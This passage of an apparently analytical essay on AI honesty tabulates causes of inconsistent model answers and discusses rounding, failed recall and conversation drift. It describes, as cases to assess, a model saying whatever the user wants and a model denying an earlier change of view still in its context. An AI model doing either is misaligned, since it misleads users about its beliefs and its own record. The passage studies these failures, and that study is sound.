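| Failed recall | No breach | Breach | Applies if a guess fills the gap | Both answers may be sincere | Developer, and the model if it ignores its own doubts |
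| Reversal | No breach | Breach if the answers clash; none for "I don't know" | Applies if the model guesses | A missing link is ignorance, not a second belief | Developer, and the model if it ignores its own doubts |
| Dates | No breach | Breach if both answers are about the same day | Weak fit, since the old answer was once true | Both answers may be sincere | Developer |
| Conversation drift | Breach if the model still holds its earlier view | Breach unless new evidence justifies the change | Applies if the model says whatever the user wants | Both may be sincere, unless the change follows an advantage | Developer and model |
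| Fragmented representation | No breach if each answer fits the belief in use | Breach | Weak fit if each fragment responds to evidence | Both answers may be sincere | Developer, once tests reveal it |

Rounding is the hardest case for the view that honesty requires consistency. A busy server can change the order in which numbers are added, which can change the rounding and therefore the word the model produces. Good faith cannot prevent this, so it is strange to call it a breach of honesty. Someone who holds this view could exempt causes outside the model's control, but they would then have to exempt sampling too, because the software draws the word after the model has computed its probabilities.

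Failed recall separates the accounts more usefully. Suppose a model names the right bassist when the opening of the article is in its context and the wrong one when it isn't. If the wrong name is a random guess that changes from run to run, the charge of indifference fits best. If the model gives the same wrong name every time and relies on it in related answers, it seems to have a mistaken belief in that context, and fragmentation is the better description. A tester can tell these cases apart by repeating the question and asking a few related ones.

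Conversation drift gives the strongest grounds for suspecting the model of dishonesty. With most of the other causes, the conflicting answers usually appear in separate conversations, so the model can't compare them. In a long conversation, its earlier answer is often still in its context. A model that supported the street artists at the start and opposes them ten rounds later can then acknowledge the change and explain it. If it instead denies any change, it is making a false claim about text it can still read. It may have misread that text, but it didn't lack the information.
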